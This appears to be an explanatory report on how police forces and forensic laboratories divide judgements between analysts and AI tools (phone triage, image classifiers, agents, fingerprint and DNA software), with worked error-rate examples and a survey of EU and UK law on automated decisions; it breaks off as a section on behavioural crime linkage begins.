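# Human-machine teaming in policing: designing workflows where AI systems make judgements alongside forensic analysts

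## Police forensic work and the tools that make judgements

Forensic work is the examination of physical and digital traces to establish what happened in a suspected crime and who was involved. In policing, forensic analysts do most of this work. Those who compare fingerprints, faces or other patterns are usually called examiners. Analysts and examiners report to an investigator, the police officer who runs the case and acts on their findings. Police forces and laboratories now also use software for part of the analyst's job. It ranks files, scores images, proposes matches between prints or faces, and writes summaries. Human-machine teaming means dividing a task so that a person and a machine each make some of the judgements and each can affect the result.

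A tool makes a judgement, in the narrow sense used here, when its output is an inference, which can be wrong even when the software works as its makers intended. Software that copies a phone's memory makes no judgement, because a wrong copy means the software is broken. Conclusions depend on tools that make judgements to very different degrees, which the forensic scientists Henry Swofford and Christophe Champod grade from 0 (human only) to 5 (algorithm only).

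Following one item of evidence through the system is the easiest way to see where the tools are used. Most of the examples below come from England and Wales, where each of the 43 police forces makes its own forensic arrangements and parliamentary inquiries have documented much of the detail.

### One phone, from seizure to trial

When police search the home of a man suspected of sharing indecent images of children, the officer in the room decides what to take. Over 90% of reported crime has a digital element, according to the College of Policing's *Towards a smart digital forensic advisor to support first responders*, and front-line officers seize most of the digital evidence. Many have little training for it. For *What you say in the lab, stays in the lab*, Ng, James and Bull interviewed 16 digital forensic investigators, who are analysts rather than the officers who run cases, from forces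 across England and Wales. One recalled a search team asking whether to seize a server that turned out to be a television remote. Another described officers missing a doorbell camera in an arson case. Some officers "have a quick look through the phone", which can alter the data on it. The messages police want may also be in a cloud account rather than on the phone, in which case a suspect can delete them from another device after release.

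A phone in police hands does not always join a forensic queue straight away. In the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Forensic science* (2025), a transcript of oral evidence, Jayne Meir, who leads on digital forensics for the National Police Chiefs' Council, explained that the investigator first has to decide which devices bear on the case and which should be submitted first. That can take weeks. Sometimes a phone is submitted only months later, because the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) has asked for it. Meanwhile, some officers plug the phone into a kiosk at the police station, a machine that lets non-specialists copy and view selected data. This front-line work currently falls outside the accreditation that forensic units have to seek, though a national framework for it is in preparation.

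When the phone reaches the force's digital forensics unit, staff triage it, which means deciding which devices, files or cases get examined first, or at all. They decide what information the case needs and which process will get it, then give the phone a priority and add it to the work queue. In a case with 30 phones, Meir said, a unit might examine ten, then another ten, and reach the last ten just before the final charging decision.

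The analyst then decides how to extract the data from the phone, which is often locked. Jake Moore, who spent ten years in Dorset Police's digital forensics unit, said in the second evidence session of the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Forensic science* (2025) that getting into a phone within 24 hours can be very challenging, even with help from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. He said units generally have to wait for a way past the operating system's protections. The police can also serve a legal notice requiring a suspect to disclose a passcode, but the analysts whom Ng and colleagues interviewed still get submission forms that read "suspect not asked".

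During examination, the analyst finds what is on the phone, and during interpretation, works out what it means by forming and testing hypotheses. For example, the analyst may need to determine whether the owner saved a picture or an app stored it automatically from a group chat he never opened. There is no reference database of human actions to compare the data against, so the analyst has to reason from how the phone and its apps behave. The analyst then writes a report that a non-specialist can follow, and the investigator decides what to do with it.

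Police can charge less serious offences themselves, but the CPS decides whether to charge more serious ones. *Mapping the Probabilistic AI Ecosystem in Criminal Justice in England and Wales* (Taka, Sevegnani and colleagues, 2025) explains that CPS prosecutors ask whether the reliable, admissible evidence makes a conviction a realistic prospect, and whether prosecuting would serve the public interest.

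Almost nothing on the phone will form part of the prosecution's case, but some of the rest may matter to the defence. Under its duty of disclosure, the prosecution must hand over material that could help the defence case or weaken its own. A police disclosure officer reviews and lists the unused material, and the prosecutor decides what meets the test. The duty comes from the Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996 and applies from the moment of seizure. The Home Office's *Digital devices* (2026), a policy for its own criminal investigators, covers seizing, extracting and retaining phone data together with the obligations under that Act. At trial, the judge decides what evidence to admit, the jury or magistrates decide what to make of it, and the analyst may have to explain it from the witness box. The defence can have its own expert examine the phone.

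Before an analyst opens any files on a phone, an officer, an investigator, perhaps a prosecutor and whoever runs the unit's queue have all made decisions about it. *Why the Digital Evidence Backlog Is Becoming a Crisis for Policing*, published by Entrepreneur United Kingdom, reports University College London research which found that these decisions are scattered across people who cannot see the wider process. Software added to one stage becomes part of this chain of decisions.

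### A fingerprint from a burglary

A fingerprint takes a shorter route than the phone. A crime scene investigator decides which surfaces to treat with powder or chemicals, and photographs or lifts any marks that appear. At the fingerprint bureau, an examiner judges whether a mark has enough clear detail to be worth comparing. If the police have no suspect, the examiner searches the mark against a national database, and the software returns a candidate list of the stored prints with the highest similarity scores, in rank order. The examiner compares the mark with the candidates and concludes that a particular person left it, that the person did not, or that the mark is inconclusive. A second examiner checks the conclusion. The report, charging decision, disclosure and trial then go much as they do for the phone.

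In a fingerprint search, the software's judgement comes between two human ones, and it determines which prints the examiner sees. A search of millions of prints will nearly always find a similar one, even if the person who left the print is not in the database, so a list of plausible candidates may not include the right person.

### Three tools on the same phone

The phone holds 20,000 images and several years of messages. The analyst could start with a hash search. A hash is a short string of characters that software computes from a file's contents. Identical files always give the same hash, and changing a single pixel gives a different one. Police keep lists of hashes of abuse images they have already identified, so the software hashes every file on the phone and reports any matches. Two different files are so unlikely to share a modern hash by accident that analysts can ignore the possibility.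 When a hash search does go wrong, somebody can trace the error to a bug or to a person who put the wrong file on the list. However, the search misses any picture that someone has cropped, re-saved or newly made.

The analyst needs a classifier for those pictures. Developers train it on large numbers of labelled images, and it gives every picture on the phone a score, say 0.87, for how closely it resembles the illegal ones. An innocent photograph of a child on a beach might also score 0.87. No line of code is at fault, so the developers cannot correct the error as they would an ordinary bug. They can retrain the classifier, but the new version will make different mistakes, so the same phone may yield a different set of flagged images after an update. The score is also easy to over-read. It means an 87% chance that an image is illegal only if someone has checked that about 87 in every 100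 images with that score are illegal, though Taka and colleagues note that one could read such an output as the model's confidence.

An AI agent is a language model that plans and carries out several steps, using other software, without a person directing each one. If an analyst asks whether the suspect arranged to swap images with anyone in March, the agent might search the messages for a word, open the two conversations that contain it, translate one of them, check where the phone was on a certain date, and write a page of summary. Each step depends on the results of the one before. Language models produce text by predicting what is likely to come next, usually with some randomness, so a second run may begin with a different search word and end in a different conversation. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project on AI in criminal justice led by Northumbria University, told a parliamentary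 inquiry that language models are "inherently probabilistic" and prone to mistakes in many instances.

An agent can also fail in ways a classifier cannot. It may attribute a message to the wrong person, take a joke literally, or put something in the summary that no message contains. The hardest failure to catch is a conversation it never opened, because nothing in the summary points to it. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026) examines 15 policing tasks that forces could give to language models and identifies 17 risks, with over 40 examples of how an error could affect the progress of a case.

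The choice of tool changes what the analyst looks at. After a hash search, the analyst starts with the matches, and the rest of the phone remains unsorted. After a classifier has run, the analyst starts at the top of a ranked gallery and on a busy day may not reach the bottom. With an agent, the analyst starts from a finished account of material that no person has yet read. When Meir told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that automation helps forces identify criminal material faster, Lord Burnett, a former Lord Chief Justice, asked whether anyone was also searching for exculpatory material. Meir replied that they absolutely were, and that the tools show where the material of interest is and is not, with all of it remaining available. That is true, but material that nobody has a reason to open does little to help the defence.

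### The vocabulary of error

Some terms recur whenever people discuss these tools, and they are easiest to learn on one example. Say that 200 of the phone's 20,000 images are illegal, and that the classifier flags 300 images, of which 180 are illegal. (The numbers are invented.)

- A *threshold* is the score above which software flags an item or reports a match. Here the unit has set the classifier to flag anything over 0.8.
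- A *false positive* is an item wrongly flagged or matched, like the beach photograph. This phone has 120 of them.
- A *false negative* is an item wrongly passed over, like an abuse image that scored 0.6 because it was dark and blurred. There are 20.
- *Recall* is the share of relevant items that the software flags: 180 of the 200 illegal images, or 90%.
- *Precision* is the share of flagged items that are relevant: 180 of the 300 flagged images, or 60%.
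- *Automation bias* is giving a machine's output more weight than its reliability warrants. An examiner who would have called a smudged mark inconclusive calls it a match because the candidate came top of the list.
- *Algorithm aversion* is rejecting a machine's output in favour of a less accurate human judgement. An analyst who once saw the classifier flag a sunset switches it off, scrolls through 20,000 thumbnails by eye, and misses more than the classifier would have.

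Lowering the threshold means the classifier misses fewer illegal images but wrongly flags more legal ones. At 0.5 it might catch 196 of the 200 illegal images but flag 1,000 images in all, so recall rises to 98% and precision drops to about 20%. The right setting depends on whether a missed image or an hour of wasted viewing does more harm, which people must decide.

Precision also depends on the share of images on the phone that are illegal. In the example, the classifier wrongly flagged 120 of 19,800 innocent images, about 0.6%. At the same threshold, it would still wrongly flag about 120 images on a phone where only two of 20,000 were illegal, and its precision would fall below 2%. A supplier's precision figure therefore means little unless one knows what mix of images the supplier tested on.

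### Leads and evidence

Investigators use a lead to decide where to look next, whereas a party puts evidence before a court to prove a fact. Leads can be wrong quite often and still be useful, if someone checks each one before acting on it and a wrong one does little harm. Evidence has to meet a higher standard. The court must be willing to admit it, the other side must be able to challenge it, and a witness usually has to explain how it was produced.

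When a police dog reacts to a suitcase, officers have a reason to open it, and the drugs inside are the evidence. The consensus at a PROBabLE Futures event was that dogs and algorithms both work best for triage, with people making the final judgement. In the phone example, the classifier's 0.87 is likewise a lead. The analyst opens the picture and sees what it is, and the picture, with the analyst's statement about it, becomes the evidence. In the fingerprint example, the candidate list is the lead and the examiner's comparison is the evidence.

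The distinction between leads and evidence is a good one, but it protects people less than it seems to. Police may search a home or arrest someone on the strength of a lead. A false negative at triage can also end an inquiry without any court hearing about it, because nobody follows up a lead that never appeared. Language models can blur the line without anyone deciding that they should. In Statewatch's *England and Wales*, Evdoxia Taka of the mapping project gives the example of a tool that inadvertently adds content to a witness statement, making a weak case look stronger, so that a prosecutor charges someone who should have faced no further action. In that example, output meant as a convenience becomes the statement on which the charging decision rests.

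### Why forces want these tools

The usual argument for adopting these tools is the backlog of devices awaiting examination. In February 2026 the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Collapsing forensic science system is a national scandal in the making* reported that the backlog in England and Wales was more than 20,000 devices and had barely improved for years. The police inspectorate counted more than 25,000 in 2022, according to The Record's *British police ‘overwhelmed and ineffective’ at digital forensics, inspectorate report finds*.

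Meir told the committee that the number had stayed about the same since 2022, while the amount of data on each device had grown, so the difference does not indicate progress. Forces also start counting at different points, so one force's backlog may include a phone that is in storage while the investigator works out a strategy, while another's leaves it out. In the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Forensic science* (2026), the policing minister, Sarah Jones, put the backlog at about 20,000 cases, each of which can involve many devices. Jones also said that the Home Office did not know how many delays there were. The 20,000 is therefore a rough figure, and it may well leave out phones that no unit has yet accepted.

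Waits for device examinations vary widely between police forces. Through freedom of information requests, Computer Weekly found 1,349 devices waiting at Greater Manchester Police and 76 at the City of London Police, where none had waited more than a month. In some areas examinations take up to two years, and some investigators of online child abuse have as many as 54 cases at once, according to *Why Do Indecent Images Investigations Take So Long?*, the defence firm Olliers Solicitors' summary of an inspectorate report from April 2026.

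The analysts whom Ng and colleagues interviewed had between about three and sixteen years' experience, and described constant overload and having to fill many roles. Most of their cases involved indecent images, sexual abuse or grooming. A classifier that sorts the images may spare analysts from viewing all of them, which is a reason to automate apart from speed. Sarah Morris, professor of digital forensics at the University of Southampton, told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that the work drives out both new recruits and veterans, and that some people have taken their own lives. But Morris also saw a danger in relying on tools, because they do not cover all devices, especially cheap brands, and lag behind software updates.

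According to Meir's figures, about a third of forces already use automation to review large amounts of digital material. The Lords committee wants a research programme to establish trusted AI tools for the digital forensics backlog, but it doubted that the system was ready for them. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords committee concerned over digital forensics backlog* quotes the committee as saying that current models struggle to meet the standards criminal justice demands.

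Some of the backlog comes from how examinations are requested, staffed and organised, rather than from a lack of software. Meir complained of officers who take every device at a scene and ask for all of them to be examined more or less at once. A clearer question at the start would do more to fix this than any classifier. The Arkansas State Crime Laboratory in the United States now works on phones as they come in, after years of waits lasting several months. Forensic's *Arkansas Crime Lab Eliminates Digital Evidence Backlog* attributes this to more staff and a better workflow.

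Demand for faster review of digital evidence is international. Cellebrite, an Israeli company that makes phone-extraction tools, surveyed 1,200 practitioners in 63 countries for a 2026 report. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Smartphones Now Involved in Nearly Every Police Investigation*, 68% called the time it takes to review digital evidence their biggest challenge, and a third said that their agency's policies forbid AI. Cellebrite has an obvious interest in the first figure, though less in the second.

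### How many tools are in use

The fullest count for England and Wales comes from PROBabLE Futures, which combined public sources with interviews between May 2025 and January 2026. It found 70 AI tools across policing, prosecution, courts, prisons and probation. Of these, 27 were live and around 34 were at trial or pilot stage, according to Northumbria University's *AI in policing* (2026), and commercial vendors supplied 52%. Statewatch, a civil liberties group, counts 27 tools as trialled and more than a dozen others as experimental or unknown, so the two sources probably distinguish trials from experiments differently.

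The project sorts tools by what they do with their input. Analysis covers classifying, matching and transcribing. Synthesis combines data to predict or profile, as when software estimates someone's risk of reoffending. Generation produces new content from a prompt, such as a summary of a statement. Statewatch counts 41 tools that can do analysis, 19 that can do synthesis and 28 that can do generation. These add up to more than 70 because one tool can do several. The phone classifier would count as analysis, and an agent would do at least analysis and generation. The hash search would be left out because the project counts only software that learns from data.

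The true total is probably higher. Taka and colleagues acknowledge in their interim report that several organisations declined to take part or withdrew, and forces do not publish everything they use. *Safeguards can't keep up with AI in policing* (Police Professional, 2026) reported that PoliceAI, the new national centre for AI in policing, has promised a public register, with a first version due in autumn 2026. The count also does not measure how much work each tool handles. Generation, the newest kind, already features in 40% of the tools counted, and the project's final report, *The Use of Probabilistic AI in Law Enforcement* (Lawal, Kotsoglou and colleagues, 2026), examines what happens when the output of one such tool feeds another.

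The United States is at an earlier stage in classifying and regulating these tools. In *An AI taxonomy for criminal justice*, Warren, Ballard and Anderson (2026) set out to classify them because agencies had adopted them with limited shared understanding of how they work. According to the AI Justice Atlas (2025), as of September 2025 the country had a growing body of state rules but no federal AI regulation and no federal framework for using AI in court. It also has no forensic regulator. Steve Rick, whose company sells phone-analysis software in both countries, told the Lords committee that specialist working groups discuss standards there instead.

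## Deciding which judgements to give to the machine

A fingerprint bureau cannot sensibly decide whether to "use AI on fingerprints", because the work contains several judgements, and software may be good at one and poor at the next. The bureau has to take the work apart first. One practical way is to follow a single item of evidence and write down every point at which a different answer would send the case a different way. For the mark from the burglary, the list looks something like this:

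- Does the mark show enough detail to compare?
- Which stored prints should the examiner look at?
- Did the same finger leave the mark and this print?
- Does a second examiner agree?
- How strongly should the report state the conclusion?

Each entry lists who makes the judgement now, what that person has already seen, and what happens if the judgement is wrong. Some decisions are easy to leave out because nobody thinks of them as decisions. For example, an analyst who stops scrolling at image 3,000 of 20,000 has in effect decided that the rest do not matter.

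Each decision needs its own level of automation, because software largely settles the database search, while the examiner largely settles the comparison that follows. People describe both steps as having a "human in the loop", but the term doesn't help designers distinguish them because it means only that a person takes part somewhere.

### Six levels of influence

Swofford and Champod (2021), in *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*, classify the ways examiners and algorithms can work together on a scale modelled on the car industry's levels of driving automation. The level depends on whether the examiner forms an opinion before or after the algorithm runs, how far the result depends on the algorithm's output, and what happens when the two disagree.

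| Level | Name | When the algorithm runs | Who or what settles a conflict | What the reported conclusion rests on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No algorithm | Never | No conflict can arise | The examiner's opinion |
| 1 | Algorithm assistance | After the examiner's opinion, if the examiner chooses | The examiner | The examiner's opinion |
| 2 | Algorithm quality control | After the examiner's opinion, always | The laboratory's written procedure | The examiner's opinion, supported by the algorithm |
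| 3 | Algorithm-informed evaluation | Before the examiner's opinion, always | The laboratory's written procedure | The algorithm's output, supported by the examiner |
| 4 | Algorithm-dominated evaluation | In place of an opinion, while a person checks that it suits the case and runs properly | The laboratory's written procedure | The algorithm's output |
| 5 | Algorithm only | With no person involved | No conflict can arise | The algorithm's output |

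At Level 1, an examiner who dislikes the output can ignore it, and the procedure provides no way to tell whether that was wise. Level 2 addresses this. For example, the laboratory might require a minimum score before anyone reports a match, and an examiner who wants to report one with a lower score has to go through a formal process to resolve the conflict. Swofford and Champod suggest that a laboratory pick a target level, start with a short pilot at Level 1, and move up one level at a time. They consider training, testing and monitoring necessary however the system is introduced.

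The scale grades only the evaluation of evidence, so a bureau whose examiners rely on a database search to find candidates, but compare them by eye, still counts as Level 0. This is misleading for someone designing a workflow, because the search has already narrowed millions of prints to a handful. It makes more sense to treat the search and the comparison as separate decisions, with the search at about Level 4.

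Influence is also different from autonomy, which is how much software does without instructions. Warren and colleagues cite a five-step autonomy scale for AI agents, running from a tool the user directs throughout to one that acts without human intervention. An agent could search a phone's messages unaided for an hour and still have little influence on the conclusion about a particular message, if the analyst then reads the whole conversation and works out the message's meaning independently. A simple program with almost no autonomy, on the other hand, can produce a single score that decides a case.

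### Before or after the examiner's opinion

The step from Level 2 to Level 3 matters more than any other on the scale because the examiner now sees the algorithm's output before forming an opinion, rather than after. Agreement between the two judgements is therefore weaker evidence that either is right than it is at Level 2.

To see how much this can matter, suppose a laboratory makes 10,000 yes-or-no comparisons. Working alone, the examiners get 2% wrong and the algorithm gets 3% wrong, and their errors are unrelated. At Level 2, they would disagree in 488 comparisons, and all of these would go to formal review. Both would be wrong in only six, and those errors would go unnoticed.

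If examiners saw the algorithm's output first, and it changed their minds in half the comparisons where they would have disagreed with it, the disagreements would drop to 244. But the comparisons in which both are wrong would rise from six to 153, because examiners would have abandoned 147 correct opinions. The figures a manager is likely to see (the number of disputes, the time spent on reviews and the rate of agreement) would all improve, even though about 25 times as many errors would get through.

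Real examiners may follow the output more or less than half the time. Their errors will also overlap with the algorithm's, since a smudged mark is hard for both, so Level 2 would catch fewer errors in practice than in this example. But the effect should be in the same direction wherever people give the output any undue weight.

An advantage of Level 3 is that an examiner who knows the score can weigh it together with details the algorithm ignores. Swofford and Champod consider the lack of this the main limitation of Level 2. A laboratory can get some of the benefits of both levels by having the examiner record an opinion, look at the output, and then revise the opinion if there is a reason to, with both versions kept on file. This takes a little time, but it also gives the laboratory a record of how often its examiners and its algorithm are each wrong, which is very hard to reconstruct once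 examiners always see the output before forming an opinion.

The order also has legal consequences. Swofford and Champod argue that if a court ruled the algorithm inadmissible, the examiner's opinion would probably still be admissible at Level 2, but the conclusion at Level 4 would probably be excluded along with the algorithm.

### Ten-prints, crime-scene marks and DNA mixtures

A ten-print is a full set of fingerprints taken from a known person under controlled conditions, usually in custody. When software checks whether a new ten-print and a stored one come from the same person, it can compare up to ten clear prints from each set. This is the one fingerprint task for which Swofford and Champod considered Level 5 practical, and such checks can run "lights-out", with nobody looking at the result. The images stay on file, so an examiner can check any result later, and if the person disputes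 it, officers can take the prints again. A bureau can also send checks with a middling score to an examiner and let the software decide the rest. The hardest error to correct is a missed match that lets a wanted person leave custody under a false name.

A partial mark from a window frame is much harder to judge. It may show part of one finger, distorted by pressure and crossed by another mark. Examiners disagree about such marks, and the same examiner may reach a different answer on another day. Swofford and Champod saw this as a reason to introduce measurement, and considered Level 2 or 3 a realistic target. They thought Level 4 was technically possible but likely to unsettle practitioners, because the available algorithms did not account for all the features that examiners use. Their assessment dates from 2021, so a laboratory choosing a level now should use current test results. Whichever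 level it chooses, the examiner should still record an opinion first, unless the algorithm has become so good that the opinion adds nothing.

Algorithms could also help with the first judgement on the bureau's list, whether a mark is worth comparing. Examiners discard marks they consider to have no value, but Swofford and Champod point out that an algorithm might extract information from some of them. Running one over the discarded marks would be a low-risk use of Level 2, since it can only add to what the examiner looks at.

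DNA mixtures do not fit the same pattern. A swab from a door handle may hold DNA from three or four people in unequal amounts, with parts of some profiles missing. Software for such mixtures, known as probabilistic genotyping, works out how probable the observed signal would be if the suspect were one of the contributors, and how probable it would be if an unknown person were there instead. It then divides one by the other:

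likelihood ratio = P(signal if the suspect contributed) ÷ P(signal if an unknown person did)

A ratio of 1,000 means that the signal is 1,000 times more probable if the suspect contributed than if they did not. The odds that the suspect contributed also depend on the other evidence, so they are not necessarily 1,000 to one.

No analyst could do this calculation by eye for a complicated mixture. Swofford and Champod describe the output in such cases as the sole basis of the information, so a court must rely on it or do without. Level 2 is unavailable because there is no prior human opinion for the software to check. The analyst decides whether the sample is good enough, chooses settings such as the assumed number of contributors, and looks for signs that the run has gone wrong, which amounts to Level 4. Any check on the answer itself has to come from elsewhere, such as tests on mixtures whose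 contributors the laboratory already knows, or a second program that models the signal differently.

### Choosing a level

How good the software is obviously matters, but the three cases differ in other ways that matter as much.

The costs of the two kinds of error are rarely equal, and they change from one decision to the next. If a score really were the probability that an item is relevant, the software should flag the item whenever that probability is higher than

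cost of a false positive ÷ (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative)

If missing an abuse image is 49 times as bad as making an analyst look at an innocent one, the classifier should flag any image with more than a 2% chance of showing abuse. If reporting a false fingerprint match is 99 times as bad as failing to report a true one, nobody should report a match that is less than 99% likely to be true. Nobody can measure these ratios exactly, but choosing rough figures makes people state a preference that would otherwise be hidden in a supplier's default setting.

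In forensic work, false negatives tend to be harder to undo than false positives, because people seldom look at what software passes over. If software puts the wrong phone at the front of the queue, the unit loses an afternoon, but if it wrongly clears a phone that the force then returns to its owner, the evidence is probably gone.

It matters whether an analyst can check an output independently, because a reviewer who can't do so can do little except approve it. An analyst can open a flagged picture and see what it shows. An analyst can also easily check that each sentence in a summary of 4,000 messages has a source, but has to read the messages to check that nothing important is missing. Where no person can check an individual output, a higher level may still be right, as it is for DNA mixtures, but the assurance then has to come from testing.

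The machine can also have more influence over a lead than over evidence. But the level of influence should depend on how people actually use the output, which can drift from the intended use, as when officers arrest someone on a face match alone.

These considerations might produce the allocation below for the suspect's phone. It extends Swofford and Champod's scale to triage, which they did not write it for.

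| Decision | Worse error | Can anyone undo it? | Can a person check the output? | Lead or evidence | Reasonable level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which seized device to examine first | Leaving the important one until last | Usually, if the force keeps the devices | Partly | Lead | 3 |
| Which images the analyst views | Missing an illegal image | Seldom, once the case closes | Yes for flagged images; only by sampling for the rest | Lead | 4, with a sample of the unflagged images |
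| Whether an image in the charges is illegal | Calling a legal image illegal | Yes, until trial | Yes, by looking | Evidence | 2 |
| Whether the owner knew the image was there | Wrongly inferring knowledge | With difficulty, after a conviction | Only in part | Evidence | 0 or 1 |

Warren and colleagues propose a similar principle for all of criminal justice. They want strict requirements on transparency, testing and oversight where the stakes are high, and lighter ones for routine administration. They also hold that algorithms alone should never determine guilt, charging or sentence. Adoption in the United States has followed nearly the opposite pattern. They found that the riskiest uses of complex AI are concentrated in high-stakes functions such as risk assessment and surveillance, while agencies have been slow to adopt it for scheduling and record-keeping, where a mistake would do little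 damage.

### The case for more machine, and for less

In 2016 the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) called for forensic methods that could be performed by an automated system or by "human examiners exercising little or no judgment". Such methods are appealing partly because they are consistent. Two examiners may disagree about a borderline mark, whereas most comparison software gives the same score every time it compares the same two images.

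In 1954 the clinical psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of simple statistical rules, on questions such as who would violate parole or do well in education. The rules consistently did better. Thirty years later, Meehl counted some 90 studies and found barely half a dozen that favoured the experts even weakly. By 2000, William Grove and colleagues had gathered 136 such studies and found that statistical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average, regardless of the task or the experts' experience. Swofford and Champod, who recount this history, think forensic examiners resist algorithms for much the same reasons that clinicians did.

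This is strong evidence against the common belief that long experience makes a person better than a formula at combining facts into a prediction. It weakens any defence of a forensic method that rests on the examiner's years in the job. The evidence applies less directly to fingerprint comparison. Statistical rules combine facts that somebody has already extracted, such as age or number of previous offences, and much of a fingerprint examiner's skill lies in extracting the facts, for example by seeing that a ridge ends at a certain point and is not just smudged there. Researchers could also find out later whether the parolee reoffended, but in casework nobody learns for certain who left the mark, so neither examiners nor algorithms get reliable feedback from it. And a laboratory cannot tell from an average advantage of 10% which errors remain, or whether they fall on the marks that matter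 most.

Meehl himself thought people should sometimes override a formula. In his example, a formula predicts whether a man will go to the cinema tonight. Someone who knows that the man has just broken his leg should overrule it. Forensic examiners also meet exceptions, such as a print from a scarred finger or a phone app that the software has not processed before. But people think they have found an exception far more often than they really have. An override therefore needs a stated reason and a later check on whether it was right.

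PCAST's standard also removes less judgement than it appears to, because someone still has to choose the threshold, decide whether a mark is clear enough to enter, and rule on which cases the method covers. In a well-run laboratory, people make these choices once, openly, and test them, which is better than making them afresh in each case. But an error in a shared threshold affects every case in which it is used, while an examiner's lapse usually affects one.

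In September 2025, the American Society of Crime Laboratory Directors called for AI to complement examiners and not replace them. This is reasonable because a person can notice that a case lies outside anything the tool's developers tested, and can answer for the conclusion under cross-examination. However, the principle gives little guidance on how to design the work. A tool complements the examiner whether it offers an optional check after the examiner's opinion or shows a score beforehand, but the two have very different effects on error. The principle also does not fit clear ten-prints, where a human check may add little besides delay, or DNA mixtures, where there was no human ability to complement.

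Part of the case for keeping examiners in charge is about acceptance more than accuracy. Swofford and Champod recommend middling levels of automation partly because people accept algorithms more readily when they keep some say over the result. They also cite experiments by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues, in which people who saw an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use it, even when they had also seen it beat the human forecaster. This reluctance is a sensible reason to introduce a tool gradually, but it isn't evidence that the tool performs worse than examiners.

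A laboratory needs to know the error rate of the whole arrangement, with its own examiners, at each level it is considering. Neither side's evidence provides this, because the studies Meehl and Grove collected compare a person with a formula, and a laboratory will mostly use some combination of the two. If the tool alone does better than the tool with an examiner who can overrule it, the overruling is doing harm and should stop. Until somebody has measured this, the safer default for anything that may become evidence is Level 2, which preserves both judgements and produces the data needed for the comparison.

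### Legal limits in late 2026

Laws on automated decisions mainly restrict decisions about people made by software alone, so they do little to limit how much a forensic conclusion may depend on software.

The EU's 2016 Law Enforcement Directive governs how police handle personal data. It requires member states to prohibit decisions based solely on automated processing that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises the decision and provides safeguards. These must include at least the right to human intervention. The prohibition does not cover most forensic tools, because an officer or prosecutor makes the decision that follows. But in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, under similar wording in the general data protection rules, that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A court that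 read the directive in the same way could treat a match score as an automated decision if the officer always follows it.

The EU's AI Act goes further, but its rules for high-risk uses, which include several in law enforcement, do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed their start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. A system already in service by then has to comply only if its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities, including the police, have to comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A police force could therefore buy a high-risk tool today and use it for more than three years before the duties apply. Some outright bans in the Act have been in force since February 2025, including one on using profiling alone to predict that a person will commit a crime.

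The postponement did not change the duties of human oversight, because the amendments set out in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) include no changes to Article 14, on oversight, or Article 26, on the duties of organisations that use a system. Under Article 14, suppliers must build a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to over-reliance, disregard its output and stop it. Under Article 26, the force must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Stricter rules apply to identifying people remotely, for instance from camera footage. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, although national or EU law can waive this requirement for police where it would be disproportionate. Police also may not make a decision that has an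 adverse legal effect on someone based solely on the output of a remote identification search of recorded footage.

Finding people who can oversee the systems may be harder than writing the rule. *Human(s) in the loop(s)* (Brandner and Louban, 2024) draws on interviews with German police investigators, data analysts and other specialists. The investigators often did not know enough about how the systems work, and the analysts did not necessarily know enough about the case to judge whether a result mattered. Brandner and Louban suggest dedicated posts that combine both kinds of knowledge, but doubt that these would be enough without wider changes in how the police are organised.

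One of the high-risk categories in the EU's AI Act covers tools that evaluate the reliability of evidence. The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* in May 2026, and the AI Act Service Desk's *Law Enforcement* gives the Commission's examples. Software that checks whether a video is a deepfake, or whether someone has altered the data on a phone, falls within this category. Software that matches bullet marks to a database does not, because the Commission regards it as a way of searching files. Software that prioritises online abuse images is also outside the category, although it may count as high-risk under another heading. Crime-linkage software, which looks for offences that the same person may have committed, falls outside the separate high-risk category for profiling suspects.

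A force that used these classifications to decide where to put its safeguards would neglect triage, where errors are the hardest to notice. A deepfake detector's result, by contrast, is likely to be challenged by whichever side it hurts. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that, under the draft guidelines, adding a human reviewer does not take a tool out of the high-risk class, because it does not change what the tool is for.

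Police in the United Kingdom work under different rules, which Parliament has recently loosened. Previously, a force could take a significant decision by automated means alone only where the law required or authorised it, and police rarely did so, according to *Right not to be subject to automated decision making*, guidance from the data protection regulator, the ICO. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that rule with new provisions in the Data Protection Act 2018, *Automated individual decision-making*, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. According to the ICO's *The Data Use and Access Act 2025 (DUAA)*, forces may now take such decisions in more circumstances if they apply safeguards. These include telling the person about the decision and letting them contest it. Where taking these steps would prejudice an investigation, the force can omit them, but it must then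 reconsider the decision with a person meaningfully involved.

A decision now counts as solely automated if no person had meaningful involvement in it, so a clerk who approves every output does not change its status. In judging whether involvement is meaningful, a force must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, and ministers can make regulations on what does or does not qualify. Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars* describes the tighter limits that remain for sensitive data, which includes fingerprints processed to identify someone. If a lights-out ten-print check alone determined that a person stayed in custody, the force would need that person's explicit consent or a law that required or authorised the decision. It would need neither if an examiner with the time and authority to disagree looked at the prints first.

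## Fitting a tool to the way analysts already work

After deciding how much influence software may have on each decision, designers still have to decide what it should show analysts, when, and alongside which other evidence. The answers depend on how analysts work now. Behavioural crime linkage, which uses offenders' behaviour to identify crimes committed by the same person, is a good case to study. British researchers have followed one tool for it from the first focus groups with analysts to an eye-tracking study on real cases.

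### How analysts link crimes by behaviour

The Serious Crime Analysis Section is a unit of the National Crime Agency (NCA), which leads the UK's work against organised crime. Its analysts look for serious sexual offences committed by the same person, and they rely on the offender's behaviour because many offenders leave no DNA or fingerprints. The UK database of sexual offences by strangers holds about 37,000 cases and records where and when each one happened and how the offender behaved.

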